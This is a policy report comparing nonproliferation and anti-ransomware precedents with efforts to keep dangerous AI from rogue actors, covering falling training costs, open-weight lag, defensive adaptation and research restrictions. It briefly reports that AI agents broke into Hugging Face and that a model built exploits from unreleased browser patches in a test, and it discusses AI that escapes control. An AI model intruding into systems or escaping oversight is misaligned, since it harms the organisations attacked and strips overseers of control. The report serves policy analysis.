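The main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons were written for states. *Resolution 1540*, which the UN Security Council adopted in April 2004, covers non-state actors, defined as anyone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". Every state must ban them from making, acquiring or trafficking in these weapons, and must punish people who help or finance them. States must also account for dangerous materials, guard them, and control their borders and exports.

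The resolution binds all UN members, so no state can opt out as it could with a treaty. But a state can still neglect its duties, and the resolution created no means of enforcement. According to the United Nations, 185 states had submitted a first report on their measures by August 2025 and eight had not. The number of states reporting had already reached 185 before a review in 2022. Only 48 states had submitted plans for putting the main provisions into practice.

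The committee that oversees Resolution 1540 has few resources. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026) found in March that it had no chair and only six of its nine experts. The United States wanted the experts to work more freely, while Russia insisted on strict direction by the committee. The committee's first voluntary guide to export controls came more than 20 years after the resolution, and *1540er* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), counts it as a key milestone. None of these figures measures whether the controls would stop a smuggler. An AI version of the resolution could make every government responsible for rogue developers on its territory, but it would need inspectors and money to do much more than produce paperwork.

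The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) aims to intercept weapons shipments. In December 2002, a Spanish warship stopped a North Korean vessel carrying missiles to Yemen, but had to release it because there was no legal basis for seizing the cargo. President George W. Bush announced the PSI the following May. Its members agree to strengthen their own laws, consider requests to search ships under their flags, and practise interceptions together. The group grew from 11 states to 116 by December 2025, according to AIDN's *APER Joint Statement*.

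The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018) lists China, Pakistan and South Africa among the countries that had not joined the PSI, an effort to intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related materials. The PSI has no secretariat or budget of its own, and it doesn't cover government ships and aircraft. China also had the word "interdict" removed from a draft of UN Security Council Resolution 1540. An agreement on AI chips would depend on China's help with intercepting shipments.

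American officials credited the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) with 11 interceptions in nine months, then about two dozen in a year, and in 2008 one official spoke of "dozens", according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Congressional Research Service says such counts are hard to interpret because the same interceptions might have happened without the PSI, and a higher number might reflect more smuggling or better intelligence. Intercepting shipments would suit AI chips, which are physical goods, but it would not stop someone from sending model weights over the internet.

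### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, evaded nuclear export controls for longer than anyone else on record. In 1972, he took a job with a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. Dutch intelligence soon began to watch him because he asked about matters outside his work. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) records that Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him so that the monitoring could continue.

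Khan used the blueprints and suppliers to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. In the mid-1980s, he reportedly began ordering twice as many parts as Pakistan needed, and sold the surplus. Western intelligence agencies apparently missed the change because they thought he was still buying only for Pakistan.

Khan's first major customer was Iran, which received help with centrifuges in 1987. Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, report that he offered Iraq centrifuges and a weapon design in 1990, but Iraqi officials suspected a trap and asked for a sample first. North Korea later received designs and some centrifuges. Libya became a customer in 1997 and later ordered a complete plant with 10,000 advanced centrifuges, for which it reportedly paid over $100 million. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that the plant, if finished, could have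 produced enough uranium for about ten weapons a year. Khan's middlemen also approached Egypt and Syria, apparently without making a sale.

Libya's order was for about a million parts, far more than Khan could take from Pakistan's stocks. He relied on workshops in several countries, and many of the workshops didn't know what they were making. One Malaysian company accepted a $13 million contract to make parts it believed were for the oil and gas industry. Middlemen then sent the goods through Dubai with false papers.

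South Africa and Turkey, where other workshops made equipment for Libya, belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export controls. Membership helped the smugglers, because companies in those two countries could import from other members with almost no checks on how they would use the goods. The malicious company in the earlier examples could benefit in the same way if its host state joined an AI agreement and then didn't enforce it.

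American intelligence had at least partly penetrated the network by 2000. In October 2003, American and Italian authorities had a German ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to the Italian port of Taranto and removed five containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme in December and revealed what it had bought. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him but kept him under house arrest. In March, another container of parts that the authorities had missed on the ship reached Libya, which reported the delivery.

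The network had been exporting for about 16 years by the time of the seizure. If such networks lasted that long on average and had the same chance of exposure each year, that chance would be about 6%. At that rate, the chance of catching a three-month training run would be less than 2%. This estimate rests on only one case, and a building with 32,000 chips is more conspicuous than scattered crates of machine parts. However, investigators would have fewer opportunities to find a short training run than a smuggling ring that operates for years.

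A lack of information was only part of the problem. CFR's *NONPROLIFERATION* reports that experts had long suspected Khan but couldn't confirm their suspicions until the seizure. But Albright and Hinderstein blame the United States and its allies for ignoring many leads because they had other priorities. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help and imposed no meaningful sanctions over its enrichment plant. Khan's case suggests that finding a hidden project in time, as premise 4 requires, may not be enough if the host country is a useful ally.

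Secrecy hampered even governments that wanted to act. *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), an article from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that Western agencies had informants inside A. Q. Khan's network by 2003. The seized parts gave the United States and Britain something they could show Libya without exposing all their sources. News of the seizure came out too early, and Albright and Hinderstein report suspicions that some members of the network used the warning to destroy evidence.

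### Biological weapons and DNA orders

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its full extent only after scientists defected, and Russia admitted to it in 1992. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

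The Biological Weapons Convention also requires members to ban biological weapons within their own territory. Japan had been a member since 1982, but that did not stop Aum Shinrikyo from trying to make them. The treaty probably helped make biological weapons disreputable, though nobody can measure that effect. An AI agreement without inspections would be as easy to violate in secret as the convention is.

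Companies that make DNA from sequences researchers send them are a better place for a control. Many compare orders with lists of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. In 2009, several large companies formed a consortium with common standards, and its members say they account for about 80% of the market. Screening was voluntary at first, which creates a weakest-link problem, because a company that skips it saves money and may attract customers that others refuse.

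*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, examined whether DNA screening software would recognise harmful proteins after AI design tools had altered them. Thousands of altered versions got past the software. *The Paraphrase Project*, by Horvitz, a co-author of the study, reports that the researchers worked with four DNA companies on a fix. Donlon reports that the updated software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences. The researchers did all of this on computers, so nobody knows whether the altered proteins would work.

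The repair went well because a few companies supply many customers, so an update at one company protects against misuse by any of its customers. The company can also see who placed a suspicious order. Developers that host their AI models can likewise update protections for all users at once and see who sent a suspicious request, but they can do neither for models they have published.

Controls on machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory are less settled. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) mentions a 2023 US executive order that encouraged equipment makers to screen their buyers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. There is also no good measure of what screening has achieved. No one has publicly identified an attack that it prevented, and there may have been very few to prevent.

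### Ransomware

Ransomware is the closest existing parallel to criminal misuse of AI. The programs are easy to copy, gangs lend them to partners for a share of the ransom, and many of the leaders live in countries that won't arrest or extradite them. Governments have no scarce material to control, so they target the gangs' servers, money and members, and encourage victims not to pay.

Police operations against ransomware gangs have had varied results. The FBI secretly entered the Hive gang's network in 2022 and gave more than 300 victims the keys to unlock their files. It estimated that this saved them $130 million in ransoms. In December 2023, the FBI disrupted another gang, BlackCat, but the gang recovered. Two months later it attacked the American payments company Change Healthcare and collected $22 million.

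In February 2024, British, American and other police seized the website and servers of LockBit, then the most active ransomware gang. The gang had a new site running within a week, but many of its partners stayed away. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that payments to LockBit fell by about 79% in the second half of the year. Police named a Russian man as its leader but could not arrest him.

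The United States launched the Counter Ransomware Initiative with about 30 other countries in October 2021. By late 2024 it had 68 members, not including Russia or China. Its members share information about attacks and help each other investigate them. In 2023, they declared that government bodies shouldn't pay ransoms. The declaration doesn't bind private companies, which are most of the victims, and the initiative can't make a non-member arrest anyone.

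The data on ransomware are better than the data on the other cases. Gangs still take most payments in Bitcoin, as Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) notes, and Bitcoin transactions are public. Chainalysis estimates the total paid each year and usually raises its estimate later, as it identifies more of the gangs' accounts.

| Year | First estimate of payments | Revised a year later |
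|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $457 million | $567 million |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | $1.25 billion |
| 2024 | $814 million | $892 million |
| 2025 | $820 million | not yet available |

The drop in ransomware payments after 2023, reported by Scott (2025) in *Ransomware Payments Dropped Dramatically Last Year*, still looks large after revision, at about 29%. Bashir (2026) reported a further 8% fall in 2025, but this is doubtful because it compares a first estimate for 2025 with a revised one for 2024. If Chainalysis later raises the 2025 figure by the same proportion as it raised the 2024 figure, the 2025 total will be about $900 million and the fall will disappear.

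Ransomware revenue fell in 2025 even though the number of attacks that gangs claimed rose by 50%, according to TodayOnChain's *Ransomware Revenue Declines for Second Year Despite 50% Surge in Attacks*. The share of victims who paid fell to 28%. On these figures, income per claimed attack fell by about 39%. However, the count of claimed attacks is biased because gangs mostly publish the names of victims who refuse to pay. When more victims refuse, the count rises even if the gangs attack no more often.

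No payment total for 2026 is available yet. Gangs claimed 4,641 attacks in the first half of the year, up from 4,381 a year earlier, according to Inside IT's *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr* (2026). Coker's *Ransomware Surges in July After Q2 Lull* (2026) reports a 19% rise from June to July. These figures predate the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks that Britain's cybersecurity agency has seen since September.

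It is unclear how much governments contributed to the fall in payments. Chainalysis thinks that sanctions and action against gangs' hosting services have raised criminals' costs, according to Crowdfund Insider's *On-Chain Ransomware Payments Dip Slightly but Remain Relatively Stable*. Chainalysis also credits victims' better response to attacks, and a company with good backups can refuse to pay without help from the police. These measures seem to have made ransomware less profitable but not less common. This benefits victims, but a similar result would help little if a single attack could cause a catastrophe.

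Safe havens limit what enforcement can do, and a state that does the stealing itself is the extreme case. North Korean hackers stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* (Garcia, 2025). That is more than twice what all the world's ransomware gangs collected.

### Why there has been no nuclear terrorism

Zheng considers the system for keeping nuclear weapons from non-state actors effective, but the absence of nuclear attacks by terrorists has at least three possible explanations. Controls may have kept the material from them, building a weapon may be too hard for them, or few of them may have wanted one. The absence is also weaker evidence of effective controls than it seems, because even if the chance of an attack had been 2% in each of the 35 years since the Soviet Union broke up, there would have been a 49% chance of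 seeing none.

A period of poor controls helps separate the explanations. Over five months in 1992, an engineer at a research institute near Moscow stole 1.5 kilograms of its highly enriched uranium in small amounts. Police caught him because they suspected him of stealing equipment. Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* reports that he had no buyer and was trying to find out whether there was a market. If terrorist groups had been competing for such material, he might have found a buyer quickly. The institute's weak controls did not lead to a weapon, which suggests that lack of interest or difficulty also helped prevent one.

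A dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, is far simpler than a nuclear weapon, and the material is much less secure. The IAEA's database contains 730 thefts and attempted thefts of radioactive material, and the material is still missing in more than half of those that happened during transport. Yet no terrorist group is known to have set off a dirty bomb. Chechen separatists left a container of radioactive caesium in a Moscow park in 1995, but they told a television crew where to find it. Neither strict controls nor great difficulty can explain the lack of known attacks, so most groups probably prefer ordinary bombs and guns.

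A few groups did want nuclear weapons. RUSI's *The nuclear black market* finds no evidence that terrorist groups such as al-Qaeda gained anything from nuclear smugglers, but it reports attempts to acquire material and expertise in the 1990s. Lack of interest can't explain why those attempts failed.

Libya's nuclear programme shows how much the difficulty of making fissile material matters. Libya had a government's resources, a weapon design and the world's most experienced supplier, Khan, but much of what it bought was barely unpacked. RUSI's article on Khan reports that some analysts blame Libya's lack of capable institutions, and that Khan also sold shoddy goods. Albright and Hinderstein thought Libya might still have finished its enrichment plant in four or five years. A terrorist group would have found it much harder. But a group that could steal enough fissile material would not have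 to make it, so this difficulty protects people only as long as the controls on existing material also work.

The three explanations therefore seem to work together, with lack of interest keeping most groups away, and controls and difficulty stopping the few that remain. The evidence doesn't show how much each contributes. The apocalyptic sect wants a catastrophe, so lack of interest doesn't hold it back. AI may also reduce the difficulty by giving its members expert help, so stopping them would depend more on controls.

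Ransomware attacks are easy to carry out, and many criminals are interested in them. The nuclear record provides no evidence that controls alone could hold back a large number of motivated people with cheap tools.

### Which AI routes resemble uranium

The five ways of getting a dangerous AI system have different precedents.

| Route | Closest precedent | Main likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Training a large model | Uranium enrichment | It needs scarce equipment in bulk |
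| Stealing weights | Khan's blueprints | The owner can't recover every copy |
| Adapting an open-weight model | Malware | Copies are free and no supplier can refuse |
| Copying a model through its answers | DNA orders, then malware | A company can stop it only while it is under way |
| Misusing a hosted model | DNA orders | A company sees each request |

Only the first route closely resembles the uranium case, and the two still differ because chips are ordinary commercial goods. A finished model is also easy to copy, whereas governments that miss a secret enrichment plant have only a limited amount of material to look for.

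Guarding a model's weights is much like guarding uranium, but once stolen, the weights are more like the blueprints that Khan took in 1975. Albright and Hinderstein warned that copies of his network's designs and manuals could become the core of a future smuggling operation even with Khan under arrest. Those designs were useful only to someone who could make or buy thousands of precise machines, whereas a stolen model needs only a few servers to run.

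The DNA companies found a serious gap and largely repaired it, which is fairly encouraging for hosted models. But the ransomware gang relies mostly on open-weight models and resold accounts. Evidence from the past few years suggests that governments can make its business less profitable, but that it will probably keep attacking.

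## How long denial can last, and what the delay is for

Enriching uranium still takes an industrial plant, eighty years after the first atomic bombs, but training an AI model to a given level of ability takes several times less computing each year. The first premise of the case for coordination is that dangerous AI systems need inputs that only a few companies and states hold. For a given level of ability, this can therefore stop being true within two years of the first model to reach it. Denial delays rogue actors, and its value depends on how long the delay lasts and what defenders do in the meantime.

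### Why the same ability gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give two reasons why a given level of AI performance gets cheaper over time. Chips improve, so a dollar buys more computing, and training methods improve, so each operation achieves more. From 2006 to 2021, the computing a dollar bought on AI chips doubled about every two years. Training methods improved faster. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing they needed to reach a fixed score on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, halved every nine months. Training a model to 93% accuracy on that test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

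Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect, since more people can afford a given level of performance each year. The same improvements also let a developer train a better model for the same money, which they call the performance effect. The biggest spenders therefore reach each new ability first, and are working on the next one by the time others catch up. A rogue actor will probably never have the best model, but it may not need it. If the best model of 2026 could help the apocalyptic sect make a pathogen, it could still do so in 2030, when far better models exist.

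Some dangerous tools may never be expensive to train. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only 10²⁰ FLOP. One H100 running at 40% of its top speed could do that in three days, for about $190 at October 2026 rental prices. Premise 1 was never true of tools that small, and Pilz and colleagues worry that similar ones could help somebody develop a biological weapon.

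### How fast the price falls

If the cost of an ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, an ability that costs *C* today will fit a budget of *B* after ln(*C*/*B*) ÷ ln *r* years. The cost would fall from $100 million to $1 million in 4.2 years if it dropped threefold a year, and in two years if it dropped tenfold a year.

Nobody knows *r* very well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that the computing needed for a fixed ability falls roughly threefold to fourfold a year. Epoch AI gets about sixfold from its index of model capabilities. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has the highest of the main estimates.

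A twentyfold drop would reduce a training run from 10²⁶ FLOP, which the sect can't afford, to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which it perhaps can. The last column of the table shows how long that drop takes.

| Yearly drop in computing | Estimate | $100 million falls to $1 million | Twentyfold drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Low end of the range | 4.2 years | 2.7 years |
| 6× | Epoch AI's index | 2.6 years | 1.7 years |
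| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.0 years | 1.3 years |
| 60× | MIRI | 1.1 years | 9 months |

The high estimates are uncertain because few developers disclose how much computing they used, so a trend may be based on a handful of models. Epoch AI mentions fits that imply absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year. But MIRI measured the right thing for this purpose, which is the least computing anyone had used to reach each level of ability. A rogue developer only has to repeat what others have done, using the known method that needs the least computing.

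A small developer may still gain less than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the benefits of better methods depend on scale and have gone mostly to developers with a lot of computing. In one comparison, as Epoch AI describes it, the design behind current models needed 6.3 times less computing than an older design in a tiny training run, and 26 times less in a run thirty times larger.

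Better data also explains much of the measured progress, and stronger models often generate that data. DistilBERT, an early model distilled from a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the computing, according to Epoch AI. Measures against distillation therefore slow the fall in a rogue developer's costs. Chip prices have not lowered those costs lately, since H100 rents had risen by late 2026.

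### Published weights shorten the wait

These calculations matter only for abilities that nobody publishes, because a rogue actor doesn't have to wait for training to get cheaper if a developer releases a good enough model first.

Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag between closed and open-weight models by finding when a closed model first reached the score of the best open-weight one. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true lag could be longer.

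Other measurements also put the lag at months rather than years. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months from January to May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag for the best open-weight model on hacking, the ability of most interest to the ransomware gang. The lag also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4–6 months on tests whose questions are public, but 8–10 months on private ones. A developer can tune a model to do well on a public test, so the private figures are probably a better guide to what an attacker could do.

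A given level of AI performance also becomes possible on cheaper machines over time. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. That finding is more than a year old and may not hold for long hacking tasks. But Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of running a model at a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. The fall is fastest when an ability is new, and slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

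Denial of a frontier ability therefore lasts three to ten months if developers keep publishing as they do now. If they stopped, it would last until a rogue actor could afford to train its own model, which for the sect might take one to three years. Limiting publication would therefore gain more time than any improvement in chip controls, at least until training became cheap enough for rogue actors to do it themselves.

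### Fifty groups

Suppose 50 groups each have an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe with AI. The chance that at least one does so within a year is 39%, and it falls to 22% if coordination halves each group's chance. That is a large proportional reduction, but it shrinks if the groups keep trying. Over five years, halving each group's chance reduces the chance of a catastrophe from 92% to 71%.

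Falling costs also increase the number of groups.

| Groups | Each group's yearly chance | Chance of at least one success in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 39% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 22% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 39% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 5% |

In the third row, the number of capable groups has doubled, which cancels the benefit of coordination. If the number doubles every year, halving each group's chance gains exactly one year. In the last row, defenders have used that year to stop nine out of ten attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why many people who support denial don't expect it to be enough.

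### Using the time

Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between an AI ability's first appearance and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argues that stopping the spread permanently would require ever more intrusive controls as costs fell. She says governments should instead assume the ability will spread and use the buffer to prepare.

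*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) describes three ways society could prepare: preventing a harmful use, stopping the use from doing harm, and limiting the damage afterwards. With ransomware, for example, an AI company might ban the gang, a hospital might fix the flaw the gang was looking for, and if both failed, the hospital could restore its files from backups. The hospital's measures work whichever model the gang uses.

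The buffer is useful only if defenders know about the danger. Pilz and colleagues want governments to make the biggest developers test for dangerous abilities and share the results, because those developers usually encounter such abilities first. If a developer told software makers about a new hacking ability two months before releasing the model, a 93-day buffer would become about 150 days. But Pilz and colleagues also warn that a developer may miss an ability that users discover after release.

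Software makers can do a lot in 150 days, and UK AISI describes the lag as "preparation time" for defenders with access to the best closed models. But a fix protects only the computers that have it. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for a Windows flaw. Two months later, the WannaCry worm used that flaw to disrupt about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England, because many computers still hadn't been updated.

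AI makes delays in installing software repairs more dangerous. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 analysed repairs to the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users, identified the flaws they fixed, and built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each. A repair can therefore reveal a flaw to attackers before it protects anybody. Browser makers can respond by delivering updates faster, but the owner of an old hospital scanner may have to wait for the manufacturer.

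Some defences take much longer to put in place than any current lag. In 2024, the US standards agency proposed giving organisations until 2035 to retire older forms of cryptography. Vaccines are faster, but regulators only authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Governments and vaccine developers have since set a goal of 100 days. If infections doubled every five days and nothing slowed them, they would multiply about a millionfold in those 100 days.

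Biological defence therefore has to begin before anyone knows what the pathogen will be. Governments can stockpile good masks, clean the air in public buildings, look for new diseases in sewage and make DNA companies screen their orders. Pilz and colleagues also suggest controls on laboratory equipment. These measures would hinder the sect even if it had an excellent model. But they take years to put in place, so an extra year of denial would be worth far more for biology than for most software.

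Adaptation helps least against an AI that escapes human control, because nobody knows what defence would be enough. Pilz and colleagues point out that even if leading developers recognised such a system and refused to release it, falling costs would eventually let someone less careful build one.

### Guarding against weak AI with strong AI

A more optimistic argument, based on the performance effect, is that responsible developers will always have better models than a rogue actor and could use them to find flaws first, detect attacks and shut down a rogue system. Responsible developers also have far more chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China.

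The argument assumes that the better model wins, but Pilz and colleagues think that depends on the task. A strong model can help protect everyone who uses a popular piece of software by finding a flaw in it, but it may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model helped to design. The leader's advantage can also run out. Once a model can provide all the useful information about a particular pathogen, making it more intelligent adds little, and weaker models can catch up.

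Having more chips doesn't guarantee a successful defence either. Suppose a developer with 500,000 chips defends 10,000 organisations against the sect, which has 3,200 chips. The developer has more than 150 times as many chips as the sect, but only 50 for each organisation, while the sect can use all of its chips against one. The defenders can share repairs, so they don't have to find each flaw 10,000 times, but they still have to install the repairs.

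In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thinks that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of publishing dangerous models, considers this overstated because a hospital can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change tactics in a week. An incident in the same article complicates the idea that strong closed models will contain weak open ones. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to help defend itself, which suggests that access to a decent model when it is needed may matter more than the existence of a better one elsewhere.

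Defensive AI also needs permission to act. Pilz and colleagues note that it might have to work inside sensitive networks without human approval of each step, and that protecting people from manipulation could mean reading their private messages. A government would then rely on the defensive AI to remain under control and on its owner to behave well. If developers can't reliably control their strongest models, using them for defense creates a second danger.

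### Stopping the research that lowers the cost

Governments could try to keep costs from falling. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) thinks that any serious restraint on AI lasting more than a few months would probably require limits on research. Without them, better methods could make controls on computing unworkable, for example by letting someone train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card.

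Barnett wants governments to act before they are sure they need to, partly because some developments are hard to undo. Governments can repair a failure in chip monitoring, but he considers it almost impossible to reverse the discovery of a better method or the release of a dangerous model. Even deleting an unreleased model might not reassure rivals, since its owner can't easily prove that no copy survives.

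Cutting research effort could lengthen the delay by years. If the cost of building an AI capability falls tenfold a year, it takes two years to drop from $100 million to $1 million. If progress were proportional to research effort, cutting effort to a tenth would stretch that to 20 years, because the cost would fall only about 1.26-fold a year. Progress would probably slow by less than that, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the best ideas. If it continued at a third of its former speed, the same drop would take six years.

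A limit on training runs might by itself reduce the gains from algorithmic progress, because the biggest improvements may help only large runs, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that researchers favoured methods suited to large runs because they expected to have more computing each year. Under a lasting limit, they might instead develop methods that make better use of small runs, which is what a rogue developer would want. The evidence doesn't yet show which effect would be stronger, and the case for restricting research depends a good deal on that.

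Enforcement would be intrusive. Scher lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden research, including full-time auditors inside AI companies, monitoring software on researchers' computers, sting operations and lie detectors. He accepts that some may prove undesirable, and that scientists have not shown lie detectors to be reliable for screening. The US government set a precedent for such auditors when it began stationing inspectors at nuclear power plants in 1978. Unlike a nuclear plant, however, a researcher with a laptop can move abroad.

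The record of restricting software is also discouraging. In the 1990s, American export law treated strong encryption as a weapon. After the programmer Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP and copies spread abroad, prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. By then, people around the world were using the program. Frontier AI research is easier to restrict, but only where it needs a lot of computing.

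Research limits would become harder to enforce if AI did the research. Barnett expects that rules aimed at human researchers would then be far less effective, because interviewing a few thousand experts would no longer be a way to find the people responsible. Scher sees one advantage, since closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

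The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more general argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that can't be put back. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear weapon at home from common materials. Cities could hardly have survived, because in a large population somebody would have used one. If only one person in 100 million wanted to destroy as much as possible, there would be about 80 such people today.

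Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. If small groups can cause the devastation, he thinks governments would need to be able to prevent almost every attempt, anywhere. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while software looks for suspicious behaviour and alerts human officers. He does not claim to have shown that the hypothesis is true, and he warns that building such a system would be risky even if nobody intended to switch it on.

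Toner and Bostrom disagree less than they seem to, because they are thinking of different dangers. Toner's approach works if people can build an adequate defence before a dangerous ability spreads, while Bostrom's applies if they can't. Software flaws seem to fit Toner's approach, because defenders can repair them. Pathogens are harder to classify, because their makers still need laboratories and supplies that governments can control without watching everybody. Bostrom's argument becomes much stronger if a downloaded model could cause catastrophic harm just by being run.

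Surveillance on the scale Bostrom describes might not work. If software wrongly flagged only one person in a million each day, officers would have to investigate about 8,000 innocent people daily. In 2014, a US government oversight board examined the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which officials had defended as a protection against terrorism. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Bostrom's devices would collect far more than phone records, so they might still work, but the board's finding suggests that governments may keep such powers without much evidence that they help.

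Those powers could also cause a catastrophe themselves. A government able to stop every secret project could also keep its opponents from meeting in secret, and it might never allow an election that would end the system. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is much milder than Bostrom's proposal, but they still concede that it would open some paths to authoritarian rule, although they expect uncontrolled AI development to open more. Their judgement depends on believing that the danger from AI is very large, and someone who thinks it is modest has good reason to reject the trade-off.

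The gentler approaches concentrate power too. Withholding the best models gives defenders more time, but it leaves a few companies and two governments in control of a technology that everybody else depends on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of what people could lose. A Māori broadcaster in New Zealand is building speech models under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that made them, and farmers in East Africa use a model on their phones to diagnose cassava disease without a signal. Neither needs a frontier model, so a narrow rule about dangerous abilities would not affect them, though it might eventually cover them if its threshold kept falling as methods improved.

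Governments can end a six-month delay in publishing a hacking model once software makers have repaired the flaws it finds. Restrictions on research have no such end point, because dangerous models would start getting cheaper to build again as soon as governments lifted the restrictions. Permanent restrictions also have to survive every future change of government in the countries that run them.
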